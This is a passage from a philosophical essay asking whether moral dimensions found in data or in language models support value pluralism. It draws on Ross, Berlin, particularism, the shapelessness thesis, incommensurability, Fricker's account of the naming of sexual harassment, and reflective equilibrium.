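Suppose consent passes all the tests for artefacts. It changes people's judgments of the hospital cases, and neither harm nor fairness explains the change. This looks like evidence for value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values, none reducible to another, whereas monists think there is only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* explains that monism is simpler but may be too simple for our ethical lives, while pluralists have to explain how basic values relate and how anyone can compare them. Monism was the dominant view for most of the history of philosophy, but Blum counts only a few defenders today.

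Monists can agree that people value many things. Hedonists, for example, believe that only pleasure is good for its own sake, and they value health and friendship because these bring pleasure. A long list of values therefore doesn't count against monism unless the items on it are good for their own sake.

It also matters whether the values on a list are meant to be basic goods or basic duties. G. E. Moore was a pluralist about goods but a monist about duty, since he thought that several different things are good and that our only duty is to produce the most good. Skelton (2024) points out in *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good* that W. D. Ross was a pluralist about both. Consent could turn out to be a new good, a new duty, or a new name for something already on the list.

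### Two open lists

In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) lists what he calls prima facie duties. An act that falls under one of them is our duty unless a weightier duty opposes it.

- fidelity: keep promises and don't lie
- reparation: make up for your own wrongs
- gratitude: return what others have done for you
- justice: prevent happiness from being distributed in a way that doesn't fit people's merit
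- beneficence: make others better off
- self-improvement: increase your own virtue or intelligence
- non-maleficence: don't injure others

Ross offers his list of duties "without claiming completeness or finality", but each duty has to rest on a circumstance that nobody can seriously consider morally irrelevant, such as having made a promise. It also has to be distinct from the others. Ross lists non-maleficence separately from beneficence because it is stricter, so we shouldn't kill one person to keep another alive.

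Ross also says that being someone's friend, child or compatriot creates duties, yet his list has no separate entry for any of these relations. Perhaps gratitude and implicit promises cover them. Consent would need its own entry only if the listed duties didn't already cover it. Suppose a surgeon operates on an unwilling patient, cures her, and breaks no promise in doing so. If this is still wrong, fidelity and beneficence can't explain why. Non-maleficence can, but only if overriding someone's will is a way of injuring them, and if it isn't, the list needs an eighth duty.

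Even a complete list of duties wouldn't settle what to do. Ross thinks there is no principle for weighing duties against each other, just as there is none for getting from a poem's particular merits and defects to a verdict on the whole. He also thinks we can never be sure we have noticed everything that counts for or against an act, since its effects continue indefinitely.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality conflict, and that no society could fully realise them all. He thought the number of values was finite, and once suggested, not very seriously, that it might be 26, 74 or 122. For Berlin, something counts as a value only if we can understand how a human being could live by it. People who would never fight a duel, for example, can understand why others once died for honour. This test would exclude a "value" of using an even number of commas, even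 if an algorithm found that it predicted choices well.

Ross and Berlin would look for missing considerations in different places. Ross reflected on cases until a principle seemed self-evident. Berlin learned about values by studying cultures remote from his own, so he would expect a collection of recent English text to miss some values. Neither gives a way to tell when a list is complete.

### From independent dimensions to basic values

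The argument from data to pluralism is that people's judgments vary along several independent dimensions, so there are several basic values. This argument also needs the premise that each dimension corresponds to something that matters for its own sake. That premise would be false if people were responding to something that doesn't matter, or to something that matters only because of a deeper value.

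A simple example shows the second kind of failure. Imagine a judge who cares about nothing except the total amount of pain. She evaluates painful procedures that differ in the number of patients, the number of minutes and the intensity per minute. For her,

total pain = patients × minutes × intensity,

and therefore

log(total pain) = log(patients) + log(minutes) + log(intensity).

If the three quantities vary independently, an analyst of her judgments will find three independent dimensions. Each will improve predictions for new cases and pass a controlled experiment. Yet we defined her as having only one value.

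A monist can say something similar about consent. Patients usually know their own lives better than their doctors do, so a refusal is a sign that the operation would make the patient's life worse. If the people who rated harm considered only medical effects, consent would improve predictions simply because it carries information about harm that the ratings left out.

Pluralists can answer by holding the monist's value fixed and checking whether the other consideration still matters. Ross does this for promises. Suppose keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else. A utilitarian, who wants to produce the most good, can reply that these figures leave out the effects on trust. Keeping the promise adds *x* units of good by strengthening trust, and breaking it removes *y* units by weakening trust, so the totals are 1,000 + *x* and 1,001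 − *y*.

Ross then raises the immediate benefit of breaking the promise to 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*. Subtracting *y* leaves 1,000 + *x* + *z*, which is *z* more than the value of keeping the promise. The utilitarian must now recommend breaking it, however small *z* is. Ross thinks that most of us, on reflection, would not. He also imagines two dying men who are alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Breaking it can't affect anyone's trust in promises in general, but it still seems wrong.

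This argument follows the same logic as the consent experiment. It is a good argument against the claim that people care about promises only because of their effects, but a weaker one against monism. Our reaction to the dying men may come from habits we formed in ordinary life, where broken promises do harm, and we may be unable to switch these habits off for a thought experiment. A monist can also accept that people value promises for their own sake but say that they are mistaken. Ross admits that he can't prove otherwise to readers who disagree and can only ask them to reflect again.

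Monists can also respond by broadening their one value. If well-being includes having promises kept to us and our refusals respected, then none of these cases refutes the view that only well-being matters. But well-being then has parts that can conflict, and monists have to compare them, a problem that only pluralists were supposed to have.

One dominant factor also doesn't show that there is only one basic value. Suppose people care about both harm and injustice, but the two scores correlate at 0.9 across the cases in a study. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are then 1 + 0.9 and 1 − 0.9, so the first component accounts for 95% of the variation. The remaining 5% comes from cases where the two scores diverge, such as an unjust act that hurts nobody, and those are the cases that could show whether injustice matters by itself.

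### What separate directions in a language model add

Yu and colleagues treat the separate directions they found inside language models as support for pluralism over the theory of dyadic morality. The psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray developed that theory, which holds that people's varied moral judgments largely come down to perceived harm between persons.

Even if the directions were perfectly distinct, they wouldn't refute this theory. The researchers computed each direction from scenarios already labeled with a foundation. Scenarios about disloyalty differ from scenarios about defilement in many ways, including the kind of harm people might see in them, so the method would tend to give different directions anyway. It would presumably also separate theft from fraud, though nobody thinks these violate two different basic values. A better test would match scenarios for perceived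 harm and check whether the foundation still changes the verdict.

Dyadic morality is also a theory about how people judge. A utilitarian can believe that people have five irreducible moral concerns and still think that only one is justified. The models learned from text by people who have separate words for loyalty and purity, so they would probably distinguish the two whether or not loyalty and purity are separate values.

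### Reasons that change sides

Most methods for finding moral dimensions rely on the assumption that a consideration always counts in the same direction. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, rejects this assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* calls particularism's central idea the holism of reasons, which means that a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it.

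Its examples include reasons for belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. The appearance no longer supports "red" at all, so this is not a case of other evidence outweighing it. Reasons for action can change in the same way. An act's illegality usually counts against it, but may count in its favour if the point is to protest against an unjust law.

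Ross's list can account for a promise that is outweighed, but not for one that doesn't count at all, such as, perhaps, a promise to help with a murder. Consent has the same problem. A patient's signature usually supports operating, but it may not if her family threatened her into signing.

Particularists are pluralists, since they think many features can matter, but they object that the entries in a taxonomy don't have fixed roles. Over and Greenberg's model, for example, could not have found a principle that counts for an act in some cases and against it in others, because they allowed no negative weights. One natural repair is to describe the feature more carefully, for instance as "free and informed consent", and another is to let features interact. Either works as long as the exceptions eventually run out. Richard Holton has argued that they may not. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia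 of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes it, each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. If so, every list is incomplete, although a list could still cover nearly every case that will ever arise in a hospital.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge objected that particularism puts pain on a par with the colour of someone's shoelaces, since either could matter in some context. Hicks (2014) reports that Alan Thomas accepts this consequence, while Dancy, Mark Lance and Margaret Little try to preserve a difference between the two. One way is to say that pain counts against an act by default, so that any exception needs a special explanation, whereas shoelace colour needs one to matter at all. Taxonomies can then sensibly list what matters by default and leave the rest to judgment.

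### Whether moral concepts have a pattern

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argued that however carefully people write down their moral outlook as rules, they will meet cases in which applying the rules mechanically strikes them as wrong. In a later essay, he suggested that there may be no way to group together exactly the things a moral word applies to using only descriptions free of moral vocabulary. Someone who didn't already understand the word might then have no way of knowing how to apply it to a new case.

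Philosophers call this the shapelessness thesis. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen defines it as the claim that no real similarity we can understand in independent, non-evaluative terms unites all the actual and possible things an evaluative term applies to. This means that there is no such pattern, not just that the pattern is too complicated for us. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks words such as "cruel" can't be split into a neutral description and an evaluation must accept shapelessness, and particularism with it.

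If the thesis is true, software that receives only neutral facts can't have a feature that matches cruelty in every possible case. Such software might also find a real moral dimension that nobody can describe without moral words.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), pointing out how much moral judgments depend on descriptive information. When we learn that someone broke a promise, we think it was wrong. We change our minds if we then hear that breaking it saved a life, and change them back if we hear that it also caused many more deaths.

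Their main argument, as Tsu (2012) explains in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, is that we learn a moral concept from a limited number of examples and can then apply it to new ones. The best explanation is that we have picked up a pattern the examples share. The pattern may be a disjunction. Suppose games 1 and 2 share feature *F*₁, games 2 and 3 share *F*₂, and games 3 and 4 share *F*₃. The four games have no single feature in common, but each has *F*₁, *F*₂ or *F*₃.

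They also argue that moral words apply because of how things are. We expect people who accept abortion but condemn infanticide to point to a relevant difference. If right acts had nothing in common at the natural level, it would be hard to see how we use the word "right" consistently.

Tsu collects several rejoinders:

- **Nobody can state the pattern.** Jay Garfield argued that a pattern would have to be short and clear for us to learn it, but nobody has produced one even for "game".
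- **Concepts may rest on typical examples.** Eleanor Rosch's experiments found that people recognise robins as birds faster than penguins. They may compare new cases with a prototype and not look for a feature that all birds share.
- **Concepts may rest on defaults.** John Horty's work on reasoning suggests that we learn rules with exceptions, such as that birds fly unless they are penguins.
- **The pattern may lie in us.** On a view like McDowell's, we can apply a concept because we share a way of life with its other users. Tsu's example is an elderly man who dances in colourful clothes for his aged parents. Chinese observers see filial piety, while an outsider could watch many such dances without understanding why the word applies.

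Garfield's objection has lost force, because neural networks regularly learn patterns that nobody can write down. Prototypes and defaults show that a concept doesn't need one feature common to all its cases. They do little to show that moral concepts are beyond software, which can measure similarity to a prototype and learn exceptions to a rule. Tsu's example of jade has the same limitation. The word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry. Tsu reasonably replies that "jadeite or nephrite" is too trivial to count as a common nature, but a classifier could still use it.

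The appeal to a shared way of life is harder to answer. A network trained on people's verdicts can imitate their responses in familiar kinds of cases, but the shapelessness thesis concerns all possible cases, so good predictions on a test set can't refute it. Text models are weaker evidence still, because their inputs already contain evaluative words like "betrayed" and "humiliated".

The case for shapelessness is also weak. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the literature, and McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against it. Väyrynen adds that shapelessness wouldn't be unique to morality. States of pain may have no physical property in common either, but we don't conclude that psychology can't study pain. Researchers could accept shapelessness and still look for moral dimensions, as long as they were willing to name what they find in moral terms.

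### Values without a common scale

Even if everyone agreed on the list of values, scoring them might distort how they relate. Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good either. Ruth Chang makes a closely related argument about small improvements. Suppose a dying patient can have eight months in hospital or four comfortable months at home, and after careful thought she considers neither better. The doctors then find a way to add a week to the hospital stay, which makes it better than the original stay. If the original options had been exactly equal, the longer stay would also have to be better than going home. Yet she may still think that neither the longer stay nor going home is better.

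Numbers can't represent the patient's comparisons. If *A* is the hospital, *B* is home and *A*⁺ is the hospital with an extra week, then a score *s* must give *s*(*A*) = *s*(*B*), because neither is better, and *s*(*A*⁺) > *s*(*A*), because the extra week is an improvement. Then *s*(*A*⁺) > *s*(*B*), but the patient denies that *A*⁺ is better than *B*.

Raz concludes that we can't compare such options. Chang thinks we can, and that they may be "on a par", a fourth possibility besides "better", "worse" and "equal". To show that very different things are comparable, she considers Mozart and a very bad sculptor, who is clearly less creative than Mozart. We can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that ends with Michelangelo. It would be strange if one small step made comparison with Mozart impossible, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too, even if neither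 is better and they aren't equal. Other philosophers think that "better" is just vague in such cases.

Software can represent either view by keeping a separate score for each value and ranking one option above another only if every reasonable set of weights agrees. Suppose the hospital scores 8 for length and 2 for comfort, and home scores 4 and 6. If length has weight *w* and comfort 1 − *w*, the totals are 2 + 6*w* and 6 − 2*w*, so the hospital scores higher only if *w* exceeds 0.5. The extra week raises the hospital's length score to 8.25, which lowers that threshold to about 0.48. If reasonable values of *w* range from 0.3 to 0.7, the longer stay ranks above the shorter one, but neither stay ranks above going home. The software should then leave the choice open. A method that assigns every option a single number can't do this. The moral graph is one such method, and its scores rank even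 values that no arrow connects.

Incommensurability is hard to establish from choices. Suppose a group of similar patients split evenly between *A* and *B*, and 95% prefer *A*⁺ to *A*. The choice model used for the Moral Machine then predicts that 95% will prefer *A*⁺ to *B*. If only 52% do, the model is wrong, but incommensurability is not the only possible explanation. Half the patients may firmly prefer the hospital and half may firmly prefer home, so a week changes neither group's choice. Or people may find it easy to compare two nearly identical options and make more errors when the options are very different. Researchers would have to ask the same people repeatedly, and ask them whether they considered the options equal.

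Incommensurability doesn't prove pluralism either. A hedonist may be unable to rank a short, intense pleasure against a long, mild one. Pluralism also doesn't require incommensurability, since someone with two basic values might be willing to trade them at a fixed rate.

### A wrong without a name

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker retells a case in which people lacked the words for a serious wrong. Carmita Wood worked in the nuclear physics department at Cornell University, where a professor repeatedly groped her and once forced kisses on her in a lift. The stress made her ill. She asked for a transfer, didn't get one, and quit. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had to state why she had left after eight years. She didn't know how to describe what had happened, so she said her reasons were personal, and the office rejected her claim.

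In the mid-1970s, Wood met a group of women at Cornell who compared their experiences and found that all of them had gone through something similar. They decided to speak out publicly and needed a name for what had happened to them. They considered "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job", and chose "sexual harassment" because it also covered subtler forms of persistent behaviour.

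Fricker calls Wood's situation a hermeneutical injustice. The shared vocabulary had no term that fit her experience, partly because women had little influence on the institutions that shape that vocabulary. People could describe what the professor did with words such as "flirting", but these made it seem harmless.

Most methods for finding missing values would have had trouble with this case. A program that sorted benefit claims would have put Wood's under "personal reasons", along with claims from people who had moved house. An interview could have done better, but only if the interviewer had let Wood describe the events at length and hadn't accepted the first label that seemed to fit. The women made their discovery by comparing experiences, and the name came afterwards.

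Recognizing sexual harassment as a wrong probably did not add a new basic value, because older ideas such as harm, coercion and unequal treatment can explain why it is wrong. Strictly speaking, then, it might not have been a missing dimension. But nobody who read the claim combined those ideas. A taxonomy can therefore be complete in principle and still fail the people it is meant to cover, and finding what it misses can be important without bearing on pluralism.

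### What it means to discover a value

Most of us would say that the professor's behaviour was wrong before anyone had a name for it. Moral realists take this at face value. They believe there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, so people can discover them. Ross, for example, considers the moral order as much a part of the fundamental nature of the universe as the structure that geometry describes.

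Some anti-realists can talk about discovering values. Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn think moral judgments express attitudes, but they can still say harassment was wrong all along, because saying so expresses a present attitude towards past behaviour. Constructivists think moral truths depend on what we would accept after suitable reflection, so for them, discovering a value means finding out what our commitments imply. Error theorists believe all claims about right and wrong are false, so they would treat the discovery of consent as a discovery about psychology.

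Realism and constructivism have similar consequences for how to treat a dimension found in data. Realists treat people's judgments as evidence of moral facts only if something makes those judgments reliable, while constructivists count only the judgments that survive reflection. Neither group has reason to accept a pattern just because it is strong and recurs in new samples.

The standard way to examine such a pattern is reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls named and applied to justice. We start with our considered judgments about cases, which exclude any we made in haste, in anger or when we stood to gain, and look for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, we revise whichever we have less reason to keep, given what else we believe about people and society, and we continue until everything fits together. Ross similarly treats convictions as the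 data of ethics and rejects one only when it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection.

Some people in the Moral Machine experiments gave criminals less protection than other humans when the alternative was killing a dog. The corresponding principle would be that a criminal record makes someone's life less worth saving. It has some support, since many people believe we should get what we deserve, and Ross would rather give a benefit to a very good man than a slightly larger one to a very bad man. But players knew only that a character was a criminal, not whether he had committed murder or shoplifted, or whether he had already served his sentence. Most people also believe that punishment should fit the crime and that a court should impose it, and choosing a car's victims by their criminal records violates both principles. We should reject the idea that a record makes a life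 less worth saving because it conflicts with too many of our other beliefs, even though the pattern is real and software that predicts people's choices would have to include it.

Consent does much better. The principle that doctors shouldn't operate on competent adults against their will explains our reaction to the hospital case. It also fits what we think about sex, medical research and contracts, and we still accept it when we imagine ourselves as the patient. This leaves open whether consent is basic, because a monist can accept the principle and explain it in terms of well-being.

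A well-known weakness of reflective equilibrium is that a prejudice can survive if everything else in someone's outlook supports it. People who start from different convictions may also end up with different but coherent sets of principles. Realists will say that at most one of these outlooks can be right where they conflict, but they can't use the method to determine which.

The result also depends on whose convictions it is based on. Ross wanted to build on the convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people. Cornell's physicists were well educated, but Wood and the women who compared their experiences with hers were the ones who gave harassment a name.
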